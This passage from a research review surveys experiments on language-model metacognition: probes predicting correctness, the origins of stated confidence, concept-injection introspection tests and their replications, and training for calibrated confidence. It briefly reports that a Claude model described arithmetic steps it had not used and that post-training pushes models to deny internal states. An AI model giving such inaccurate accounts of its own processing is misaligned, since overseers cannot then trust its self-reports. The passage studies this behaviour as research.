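| School maths word problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The outside predictor was slightly better on trivia, but most of its advantage probably came from quirks in those questions, since it did much worse elsewhere. The probe transferred well to other facts and to simple sums, but hardly at all to word problems. Stated confidence was the weakest of the three on most sets, although Llama 3.3 70B's reached 0.91 on simple arithmetic, higher than its probe.

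Some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format. Those questions had lower probe scores than questions the models answered incorrectly, which suggests that the direction is related to abstaining. But Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did not intervene on the direction, so their results do not show that it causes abstention. The highest-scoring examples also suggest that the direction tracks familiarity. On birth-year questions, Mistral's highest-scoring correct answers were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and one of its highest-scoring errors was about A. A. Milne, whose birth it dated ten years too late.

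Probes trained on mathematics problems can help predict a model's success on mathematics. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used about 4,000 competition problems with data on how hard school students found each one and how often a model solved it. Their probes' predictions had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with difficulty for students, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's success rate. Still, the probes trained on a model's results predicted its failures better than the students' results did.

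This shows that the models encode more than how hard problems are for humans, but it doesn't show that the signal is specific to one model. Ashuach and colleagues found that a model's own activations gave no advantage on mathematics.

Reasoning makes success harder to predict from the question. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the AUROC of a linear probe on maths problems fell from 0.78 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.64 at the highest, while the share of problems solved rose from 87% to 92%. This may be because much of what decides the outcome happens during the reasoning. However, a more flexible probe still reached 0.76 at the highest setting, so some of the information was present in a form the linear probe could not detect. Lugoloobi and colleagues also used their probes to choose which of several models should handle each problem. On one set of competition problems, this matched the accuracy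 of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost, despite the probes' errors.

Probes can also read the activations after the model has answered, but if its right answers tend to be short and its wrong ones long, for example, the probe can learn to detect length instead of correctness. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to prevent this by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to detect whether that word was correct. Right and wrong answers each appeared equally often with both words, so length alone could not predict the label.

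The probes, trained on trivia for three small models, reached an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.76 on new trivia questions, 0.68 to 0.74 on a second set of questions, and 0.57 to 0.68 on a third set about obscure entities. They did better than ordinary probes in five of the six tests on the two unfamiliar sets. For Gemma 2 2B, the ordinary probe's AUROC fell from 0.77 on trivia to 0.54 on obscure entities, while the new probe's fell from 0.76 to 0.65.

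The design reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a probe that can combine cues could still learn that "True" is usually appropriate after a short answer and "False" after a long one. Bhandari and colleagues also tested the trivia probes on activations from answers with no word added. The probes still worked for Gemma, but were close to chance for Llama and not significantly better than chance for Qwen. In Llama and Qwen, the probes may be detecting a judgement that arises only when the added word raises the question of truth.

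### Where stated confidence comes from

When asked how sure it is of an answer, a model could work out its confidence on the spot or retrieve an assessment it formed when it processed the answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated which of these happens, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contained, in order, a trivia question, the model's own earlier answer, a line break, instructions to choose one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and the word "Confidence" followed by a colon.

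A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break cannot depend on the later request for confidence. If changing those activations changes the stated confidence, the model must have computed information relevant to that confidence before the request.

Steering at the line break raised and lowered the stated confidence, and worked best in layers 21 to 25 of the network's 62. Steering at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35, which is consistent with a signal that forms at the line break and reaches the colon in later layers. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

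The researchers next replaced the activations for the answer with averages from other questions, and the stated confidence fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations in a single layer at the line break recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring them one token later recovered none.

The line break might have carried only the answer's content, from which the model then worked out its confidence. To test this, the researchers swapped the activations at the line break between questions. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the confidence stated for a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised stated confidence. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had no such directional effect, even though they also introduced content from another answer.

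Finally, Kumaran and colleagues blocked particular routes through the network, using a shorter prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9. Blocking the routes from the question and answer to the colon changed the first token of the confidence rating in about 10% of cases, no more than in a control condition. Blocking the route from the line break to the colon changed it in about 21%. So Gemma seems mostly to retrieve an assessment rather than compute one on request. The partial effects suggest that other routes contribute too, and the researchers describe retrieval as the dominant mechanism rather than the only one.

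Probing alone would have been misleading. A probe could also detect confidence at the token after the line break, but none of the interventions there had any effect, so Gemma apparently did not use the information from that position.

The result was similar in Magistral Small, a reasoning model from Mistral, except that replacing the activations at the line break with an average did not disrupt its stated confidence. Probes at ten points along the reasoning trace predicted the model's later stated confidence more accurately as the trace went on, so information about confidence could probably reach the colon from the trace instead of the line break.

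They also tested whether the stated confidence was just a report of the model's token probabilities. Six summaries of the probabilities for the answer, such as the average and the lowest, together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence. To measure what the activations at the line break added, they subtracted that share from the share explained by both together:

R²_added = R²_both − R²_probabilities = 0.48 − 0.10 = 0.38

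The activations therefore explained a further 38%. Intervening at the token just before the answer, where the network computes the probabilities for the answer's first word, did not change the stated confidence either.

The extra 38% concerns Gemma's stated confidence, not its accuracy. Average token probability separated right from wrong answers slightly better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71. Some of what the activations add may be useful evidence about the answer, and some may be bias or a habit of choosing certain phrases.

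Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma evaluates how well the answer fits the question, and call this a "second-order" account of confidence. In decision research, that term means that confidence is based on signals partly separate from those that produced the choice. Confidence of this kind does not require second-order representation, because checking whether "Sydney" fits "the capital of Australia" need not involve representing anything about the model. Gemma also read the answer as text in a new prompt, so putting another model's answer in the same place would show whether the assessment depends on which model wrote it.

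### Is familiarity a judgement about knowledge?

One objection is that all of these signals are part of ordinary answering. A network has to recognise "Michael Jordan" to process a sentence about basketball, but recognising a name is different from judging what the network knows about the person. The Karpathy error supports this objection, because a real judgement about knowledge should have depended on whether Claude could name one of his papers.

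Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature in an earlier Gemma chat model that predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. The feature was also active on news reports in which the cause of a fire was still under investigation or the police had not disclosed someone's condition. It seems to represent that something is unknown, regardless of who lacks the knowledge. The researchers warn that a model's awareness of which entities it knows may be specific to recalling facts and need not imply other kinds of self-knowledge.

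The objection is a good reason not to describe these signals as a model's beliefs about itself. But it does not refute the regulation claim, which requires only that a signal varies with the chance of error and changes what the model does. Familiarity meets the first condition because models tend to know more about familiar names, and the interventions on Claude and Gemma 2 support the second. A signal can be part of the object-level work and still regulate it, as when a faint memory leads a monkey to decline a test.

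*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about how models decide whether to answer. The researchers gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options, then repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain. GPT-4o's confidence in the first round, taken from its token probabilities, predicted which questions it later declined to answer. This confidence was a much better predictor than GPT-4o's accuracy on each question over 20 runs with the options shuffled. GPT-4o was about equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 77%.

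They then steered Gemma 3 27B along a direction for confidence. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7% under the strongest push towards high confidence. This large effect is less surprising given that they built the direction by comparing questions where the best answer had far more probability than the abstain option with questions where the two were close. The direction may therefore partly encode a preference for or against abstaining. They attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving from the abstain option to the answers, but that shift is nearly the same thing as the decision it is supposed to explain.

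The models also used their confidence rather poorly. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, yet its accuracy on the rest was only 69%, compared with 64% when it had to answer everything. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90, so withholding the least confident answers would have raised its accuracy much further. This may be partly because the prompt included a false warning that some questions might have no correct option.

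Wording mattered even when the instruction was explicit. In another experiment, the researchers told models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. The prompt they used for the other models barely worked on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. They then generated 20 paraphrases of it, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%.

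A signal based on familiarity will regulate answers well when familiarity and knowledge are correlated. It should help most with questions about people the model has never encountered, and least with obscure facts about famous ones. To test this, researchers could vary how well known the person and the requested fact are, and measure which of the two the "known answer" features depend on.

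## Experiments on reporting internal states

A model's account of its internal processes is hard to check. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. Several mechanisms in the network contributed to the right answer, including one for sums near 92. When the researchers asked Claude how it had worked out the sum, it described steps it had not used. They could tell only because they had already traced the computation.

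A model's report about its internal state is easier to check if the researcher already knows what the model should report. One way to arrange this is to compute a label from the model's activations and ask the model to give that label. Another is to add a pattern to the activations and ask whether the model detects it.

### Neurofeedback

In neurofeedback, people watch a live measure of their own brain activity and try to change it. For example, a computer turns a person's brain response to frightening pictures into a fear score, and the person tries to lower the score by imagining friendly spiders.

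Li and colleagues replaced the brain scan with a model's activations. They took sentences describing moral or immoral behaviour, averaged the activations over each sentence's tokens, and scored the average along a chosen direction w, as a probe does. They then gave each sentence one of two labels, depending on whether its score was high or low. Finally, they prompted the model with a series of labelled sentences and a new sentence to label.

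Llama 3.1 8B became more accurate as the number of examples grew. It did best on the direction that separated moral from immoral sentences. It also did fairly well on the directions along which the activations varied most, and less well on those with little variation. Its accuracy was always well below that of an ideal observer of the activations. Li and colleagues conclude that models can monitor only a small part of their activations, a "metacognitive space". Models could also shift their scores when told to imitate one of the labels.

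However, a model could pass this test without monitoring its activations. If one label mostly goes with kind acts, the model can learn this from the examples and judge the new sentence by its meaning, as a person could. Singh and colleagues tested this by shuffling the moral labels before training the classifier that defines w, which made w an arbitrary direction unrelated to morality. The new labels still came from the model's activations, so a model able to read them could in principle report the labels. But accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the more common label.

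For the directions of greatest variation, small classifiers trained on the input embeddings matched or beat the models. Input embeddings are the numbers that represent each token before the network has processed any context.

The controls show that the task does not require privileged access, although the models may still have used some. The task is also a harsh test of self-monitoring, because training gives a model no reason to track an arbitrary direction, whereas a signal of uncertainty could be useful in many tasks. The controls therefore remove this evidence for self-monitoring, but they do not show that models cannot monitor more useful states.

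A version of the experiment in which models report something closer to confidence has the same problem. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave models evidence for claims that contradicted what they had learned, such as that Rome is the capital of France. They measured how strongly the activations favoured each answer, sorted the results into three groups, and asked the models which group each case belonged to. The models were right 42% to 54% of the time. Singh and colleagues' classifiers, which received only the embeddings of two names such as "France" and "Rome", were right 50% to 57% of the time.

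Injecting a state that encoded the false answer also changed the models' reports, although the text stayed the same. Singh and colleagues reply that this shows only that the models use the state, which may just represent Rome. They suspect that the classifiers relied on how common the names are, a cue that fails when both names are common, such as Sydney and Canberra.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can control their activations when the text is fixed, so that they cannot use its meaning to do so. Each model repeated one sentence for 50 turns and tried to raise a score computed from its activations, without being told what the score measured. In one version the score rose with positive sentiment, in another with negative sentiment, and in a third it was random. If the models could control their activations, the first two versions should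 have pushed the activations in opposite directions. Instead, in the middle layer, the activations drifted towards positive sentiment in all three. Across four models, three sets of sentences and five layers, some effects were statistically significant, but small and inconsistent.

The models had little chance to find a strategy, because they could write only the sentence and had no separate reasoning trace. Lindsey made the task easier by naming the target. When told to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence, Claude models represented aquariums more strongly than when told not to. Lindsey notes that this may not require introspective awareness. The network could carry the word over from the instruction. A model can withhold a doubtful answer without this kind of control, since it only has to change what it writes.

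### Injecting a concept

With concept injection, a model cannot work out the correct report from the prompt. Lindsey obtained the pattern for "bread" by recording Claude's activations just before it replied to a request to talk about bread, then subtracting the average activations for other words. Lindsey then added a multiple of this pattern to the activations at one layer, as in steering.

Lindsey told the model in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and would do so on half the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. When Lindsey injected a pattern taken from text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting.

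Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before naming the concept. Otherwise, the model might have noticed that it was writing about the concept and inferred that the thought had been injected. Requiring this order supports the criterion that the state must influence the report internally, and the comparison with trials without injection tests whether the report depends on the state. By this standard, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, and Claude Opus 4 did about as well.

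That low rate is meaningful because false positives were rare. A model that said "yes" at random on a fifth of trials would do so equally often with and without injection. The finished Claude models produced no false positives in 100 trials without injection, so their true false-positive rate is probably below 3%. Some versions trained to avoid refusals had many false positives, and base models had so many that they showed no net ability to detect injections.

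Results also depended on the concept and the question. Claude Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random patterns had no effect until they were as large as a concept injected at four times the usual strength. Even at that size, Claude detected only 9 in 100. When Lindsey simply asked whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" replies from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested it had detected the injection.

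Lindsey's experiment with an out-of-place word is closer to self-evaluation. Injecting "bread" before the word appeared made Claude accept the word as intentional, but injecting it afterwards, during the question about the word, did not. Claude therefore seems to compare the word with an earlier state that represents what it was about to write. The effect was strongest at a different layer from the one that worked best for detecting injected thoughts, which suggests a separate mechanism. Such a check could catch a word that someone else had put into Claude's reply, but not an error like "Sydney" if Claude was about to write it anyway.

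### An injected thought or an unusual prompt?

Lindsey suggests that a simple anomaly detector could explain the reports of injected thoughts. Such a detector would respond when activations differ from what the context would normally produce. In Lindsey's trials, a model's state was unusual exactly when someone had altered its activations, so the results could not show whether the model was reporting the unusual state or the alteration.

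Singh and colleagues separated them by adding a third kind of trial, called "gaslight". The prompt in these trials told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept, which could make the model's state unusual without any injection. When the models could report only an injection or nothing, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with very few false positives on ordinary trials. But they also often reported an injection on the gaslight trials.

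Singh and colleagues then gave the models a third option, to report that the prompt had been manipulated. Llama performed near chance and chose injection disproportionately often, while Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options but failed with three. The researchers could not test Claude Opus 4.1 in this way because they had no access to its activations.

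These results undermine the claim that the models were detecting injection specifically, but they do not rule out all monitoring. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a system could represent the content of its internal states without representing where that content came from. Similarly, a person with a song stuck in their head may not know whether they heard it that morning or remembered it.

An anomaly signal could still improve a model's confidence estimates, since unusual questions are often difficult. But it would be unreliable, because a strange question may have an easy answer and a common misconception may cause no anomaly.

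### Detecting something without identifying it

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B and found that the models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injected thought in 53.9% of usable replies and Llama in 31.7%. Their best rates for naming the concept were 13.9% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injected thought in the trials without injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

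Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3%. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words rather than words related to the concept. One would expect related words, such as "flour" for "bread", if the models had partial access to the concept.

Lederman and Mahowald propose that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. The injection continues while the model writes, so it may eventually push the model towards the right word even if the model hasn't identified the concept. The timing fits this account, since wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's reply, while right ones took up to about 43 words on average, depending on the layer. When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen reported a thought about as often as it did with continued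 injection, but at the later layers it mentioned the injected concept much less.

Another experiment replaced each model's initial "Ok" with the injected concept, such as "Bread". This helped both models name the concept more than it helped them detect an injection.

*Introspection or entropy?*, a post about open models, tested the same idea by asking about one concept while injecting another. For example, a model might be asked whether it detected a thought about oceans when the injected concept was masquerades. In 14 models, a matching concept did not produce a significantly larger shift towards "yes" than a mismatched one. The post treats this as evidence against introspection, but the same result would also be expected if the models could detect a disturbance without identifying its content.

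A similar split could occur with confidence, where a model might register that something is wrong with its answer without being able to identify the error. That would be enough for it to check a calculation or ask for help, but its explanation of the doubt could be unreliable.

### More doubt or more "yes" answers?

Injection might also produce "yes" answers by affecting the way a model answers questions in general. Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and "yes" answers did not become more common. *Introspection or entropy?* argues that this control can miss a large effect. Let Δ be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", before the network converts scores into probabilities. Considering only these two answers,

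p(yes) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ))

Suppose injection raises Δ by 3 regardless of the question. If Δ starts at −10 when a model is asked whether the Earth is flat, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.005% to 0.09%, so the model still answers "no". If Δ starts at −2 when the model is asked about injected thoughts, the probability rises from 12% to 73%, so the answer changes to "yes".

The post therefore compared changes in Δ. Averaged over the 14 models, injection shifted the detection question no more than it shifted plainly false factual statements. But the models varied widely, from a difference of 4.14 in favour of detection for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters to 2.83 in favour of the false statements for one with 32 billion. Injection also tended to pull Δ towards zero, weakening both confident "yes" and confident "no" answers. In some models, then, a report of an injected thought may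 be a side effect of a general increase in uncertainty.

Lederman and Mahowald used questions that more closely resembled the detection question. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injected thought in another model as in itself, so they concentrated on layers where it reported one much less often in the other model. Even at those layers, in 29% of usable replies at one setting, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts of its own more often than either. The first comparison is less persuasive because they chose layers where it favoured introspection, but the questions about hands and the cow provide some independent support.

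A test without "yes" or "no" answers avoids much of this problem. A comment on the post *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* describes injecting a concept into one of five sentences and asking the model to identify the sentence. Larger models were more accurate. The comment argues that success requires genuine access to internal states, but this doesn't follow, because the injected sentence might attract more of the network's attention and so become the most likely choice, without the model representing that anything had happened to it.

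### A signal that the model denies

A model's "no" when asked about an injected concept can also be misleading. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (*Latent Introspection*, 2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first part of a conversation. They removed the injection before asking about it, so the model had to rely on stored results from earlier tokens. They also fixed the earlier reply in advance so that it contained no clues.

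With a plain prompt, injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, along with the summary of Lindsey's paper. With these additions, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% with injection and 0.8% without it.

They also used a *logit lens*, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into word probabilities as if the network ended there. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% in the later layers but fell sharply in the last two or three. This is evidence of a signal that often doesn't show in the final answer. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in their two models.

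The added document barely raised the probability that Qwen would say "yes" without injection, so it did more than make the model readier to say "yes". Converted to the scale of Δ, the average probabilities imply that the effect of injection grew from about 0.4 to 4.4, so the change is not just a result of measuring probabilities instead of scores. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect.

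Responses to control questions with obvious answers also barely changed, but responses to questions that invite misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points. In several versions of the prompt, they shifted more than responses to the question about injection, so some of the effect could still come from general uncertainty.

Qwen also retained some information about the injected concept. The researchers asked it to choose the concept from a list of nine and read its choice from the later layers. Perfect identification would provide log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, of information about the concept, and the best prompt gave 1.66 bits. The model almost always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that such information may persist without the model recognising it, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this.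 The model could not reliably tell whether an injection had occurred when given the prompt that revealed most about the concept.

The effect of the prompt is hard to predict. A vague question about whether some concept seemed salient worked well even without the document, and worked best with meaningless filler text. The document that helped Qwen lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A good result with one prompt therefore cannot show how well a model reports its states in general.

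The same caution applies to confidence. A model's answer may express certainty even when the model has an internal signal of doubt, and a different prompt might reveal that signal. But researchers would still have to check whether the resulting confidence matches the model's accuracy, since a prompt can also produce doubts unrelated to errors.

### How a default "no" is switched off

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues traced how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept. By default, "gate" features in the later layers promote the answer "no". The injected concept activates some of a very large number of "evidence carriers", features that each respond to disturbances in a particular direction. The activated carriers together suppress the gates, which makes "yes" more likely.

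When the researchers returned the main gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they gave the gates the activity typical of an injection but injected nothing, Gemma reported a thought on up to 25.1% of trials. The gates are therefore an important but partial cause. Returning them to normal had less effect on Gemma's ability to name the concept, which peaked at later injection layers. This agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's finding that detecting and naming are largely separate.

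The researchers also tested whether some concepts simply push Gemma towards "yes". If one direction did this, the opposite direction should push it towards "no". But for 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, Gemma reported a thought both when they injected the difference between the two concepts and when they injected its opposite. A single "yes" direction cannot explain this, though it may contribute to the effect.

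The table shows how often different versions of Gemma reported a thought.

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | With injection | Without injection |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | about 40% | 42.3% |
| After post-training | 10.8% | 0% |
| After post-training, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The base model said "yes" often but did not distinguish between the two conditions. Post-training made it much more selective. In a related experiment on OLMo, an open model with published versions from each stage of training, this selectivity first appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Fine-tuning on example responses alone did not produce it.

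Removing the direction associated with refusals made Gemma report far more of the injections, probably because post-training also teaches models to deny having thoughts. Macar and colleagues then trained a single pattern to add to the network's activations, which raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts not used in training the pattern, without adding false positives. They think the pattern mainly makes the model's reports more assertive and does not create a new mechanism.

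The circuit resembles one that makes Claude 3.5 Haiku decline a question by default until it recognises a name. In both, a signal has to suppress a default response, but they respond to different things and nobody has shown that they share any parts. One result hints at a link with confidence. The direction that best separated easily detected concepts from the others was associated with words such as "facts" and "knowledge" at one end, and "confused" and "ambiguous" at the other. This direction may reflect something like certainty, but those words are only a rough guide to what it does.

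A mechanism with many parts can still be an anomaly detector. Researchers could test whether this one responds specifically to injection by running Singh and colleagues' gaslight prompts on Gemma and checking whether the prompts suppress the same gates. If they do, the circuit tracks unusual states whatever their cause.

### Replications on more models

The replications disagree even about the same model. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a LessWrong post, found no trial that met Lindsey's strict standard, although Lederman and Mahowald reported many detections in that model. The post's layer search covered only layers after the one where Lederman and Mahowald had the most success. Lederman and Mahowald also calculated their detection rates from usable replies rather than all trials. If injection left 10% of replies usable and 30% of those reported a thought,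 only 3% of all trials would count as detections.

In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models, tested explanations that do not involve introspection, and examined how accurate reports relate to models' tendency to deny having mental states. The results were "fairly messy". Shiller concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection and generally weaken the case for it, though there is no definitive answer yet.

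The most plausible candidates are models whose activations only their developers can examine. Shiller argues that developers should now have to show that these models differ from open ones. That is reasonable, since a higher success rate in Claude would not by itself rule out the same explanations. Anthropic could run the gaslight condition and the questions about other models on Claude, and publish the results for all trials, including those with unusable replies.

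### Accurate about the state, wrong about the answer

Even perfect detection of injected concepts would not show whether an answer is right. The injected concept may be unrelated to the question, and a model can wrongly name Sydney as the capital of Australia without anything unusual in its activations. Accurate reports of an internal state improve confidence estimates only if that state varies with the chance of being wrong.

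When Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma's stated confidence, the rating reflected the altered state, but the answer was no more or less likely to be right than before. Researchers could alter the confidence signal and ask the model whether anyone had tampered with it. If the model detected the change and corrected its rating, its ability to monitor its internal state would have improved its confidence estimate.

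## Training models to predict their own accuracy

Developers can train a model to predict its own accuracy using a record of which questions it answered correctly. This training works well on questions similar to those in the record but transfers less well to unfamiliar subjects, particularly when the model is confidently wrong.

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined what ten small open models learn from this kind of training. They used five sets of multiple-choice questions: academic questions with four or ten options, arithmetic questions with four or ten, and medical questions with four. The models had to estimate their accuracy before answering and without writing out their reasoning, so they could not check an answer they had already given. The researchers defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the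 correct option.

The researchers tested models on whole topics that they had left out of training. For example, a model might train on surgery and psychiatry and be tested on ophthalmology. Before training, they asked each model to predict its accuracy as a percentage, and these predictions had an average correlation of only 0.04 with its actual accuracy. They then attached a linear probe to the end of the network and trained it, along with a small set of extra weights inside the network, to predict accuracy. On the held-out topics, the correlation rose to 0.73.

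The two figures do not isolate the effect of training, because the first comes from written percentages and the second from a probe. Probes can often predict correctness in models without this training, so some of the increase may come from reading activations instead of text. Testing a probe on the original network would show how much. The written test was also harsh, because models had only five tokens to reply and those trained as assistants received the question without their usual chat format. The extra weights left the network unable to answer questions, so the training produced a separate confidence estimator built from the model, not a model that states its confidence better.

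### Accuracy or consistency

The trained estimators turned out to follow two different signals. One was accuracy, and the other was output consistency, which Yax and colleagues define as

consistency = 1 − H/log M

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options, and M is the number of options. The table shows how much the two can differ with four options.

| Probabilities | Correct option | Accuracy | Output consistency |
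|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 | First | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 0.95, 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 | Second | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | Any | 0.25 | 0 |

In the second row, the model would give the same wrong answer nearly every time. An estimator that tracked accuracy would give 0.02, while one that tracked consistency would give the same confidence as in the first row.

On arithmetic, the estimator's predictions for Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with the model's accuracy (0.99) than with its consistency (0.84). On medical questions, they correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81), and were far too high on many questions that the model reliably got wrong. The estimator never predicted an accuracy below 25% on the medical questions, the level of random guessing, although the model's accuracy on many of them was much lower. Most of the other models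 showed the same difference between arithmetic and medical questions.

Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test resembled the training. The arithmetic test consisted of multiplications by a single digit, and the training questions included harder multiplications and single-digit additions and subtractions. Ophthalmology and surgery are much less alike. When they tested the arithmetic estimators on academic and medical questions, the estimators' confidence also switched to following consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was in meaning from the training questions, the more closely confidence matched consistency instead of accuracy.

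On the academic and medical sets, the estimators first learned to follow consistency. With more training, they predicted accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still followed consistency on the held-out topics.

A probe at the end of the network might copy the option probabilities, which the network computes from the same activations. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with the probe in the middle of the network. The correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, but the estimators still followed consistency. This rules out direct copying, although the extra weights may have caused the first half of the network to compute the answer earlier than usual.

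Following consistency may be the best that a model can do on unfamiliar questions. Suppose it gives 0.95 to one option on each of 100 questions and that option is correct on 80 of them. If nothing in its activations separates those 80 questions from the other 20, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average accuracy:

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.02 ≈ 0.76

The model should then give 0.76 for all 100 questions, including the 20 it gets wrong. Yax and colleagues similarly suggest that a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, in which case it may not be able to detect the error itself.

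They compare accuracy tracking to "third-person" metacognition, because an outside observer could also learn from past results which topics a model is good at. They call consistency tracking "first-person" because it reads out a property of the model's own state. The "first-person" label needs a further test, because models tend to find the same questions hard, and a different model trained on the same record might predict this model's consistency about as well as the model itself can.

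### Teaching a model to state its consistency

In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state better confidence percentages. The models answered in the same format before and after training, so the comparison doesn't mix formats. For each training question, the researchers sampled ten answers and measured the share that matched the most common one. The training target was how often answers with that level of agreement were correct. For example, if answers with 90% agreement were right 60% of the time, the model learned to state a confidence of about 60%.

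The table shows the results for GPT-4.1-mini after training on the first three sets together.

| Questions | AUROC before | AUROC after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| School maths | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Trivia | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Common misconceptions (new) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
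| Medicine (new) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Law (new) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

The model's answers were about as accurate as before, so the higher AUROC reflects better confidence estimates rather than better answers. The gains were much smaller on the new subjects, and calibration worsened on questions about common misconceptions. Confidence learned from consistency is probably least reliable on such questions, because a model may repeat a popular misconception on every run.

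When Steyvers and colleagues trained the model on the raw agreement instead, AUROC hardly changed, but the calibration error on academic questions rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Agreement therefore determined how answers were ranked, and the record of right and wrong answers determined how much confidence each level of agreement justified. That confidence can differ between subjects, since 90% agreement may mean 60% accuracy in one and 85% in another.

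They also added a little random noise to the target percentages. On trivia, the model trained with noise used 81 different confidence values, while the one trained without it used 12. Overall AUROC and calibration were almost the same. Dai and Wang had found that models mostly reuse a few round numbers, but this result shows that using more distinct values does not by itself make the estimates finer.

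In a second task, the model saw two questions and had to choose the one it was more likely to answer correctly. Training on either this task or the percentage task did not improve performance on the other. If both relied on the same estimate of uncertainty, one would expect at least some transfer. Training GPT-4.1-mini on both tasks worked better, raising AUROC for its percentages to 0.76 on misconceptions, 0.79 on medicine and 0.66 on law. But Llama was worse at choosing between questions after training on both tasks than after training on that task alone.

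### Rewards that make honest confidence pay

Ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable answers rewards correctness but ignores the model's confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted the Brier penalty:

reward = a − (c − a)²

If an answer has a probability p of being right, the model's expected reward is highest, at p², when it states a confidence of p. A model with a 60% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it states 100%. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

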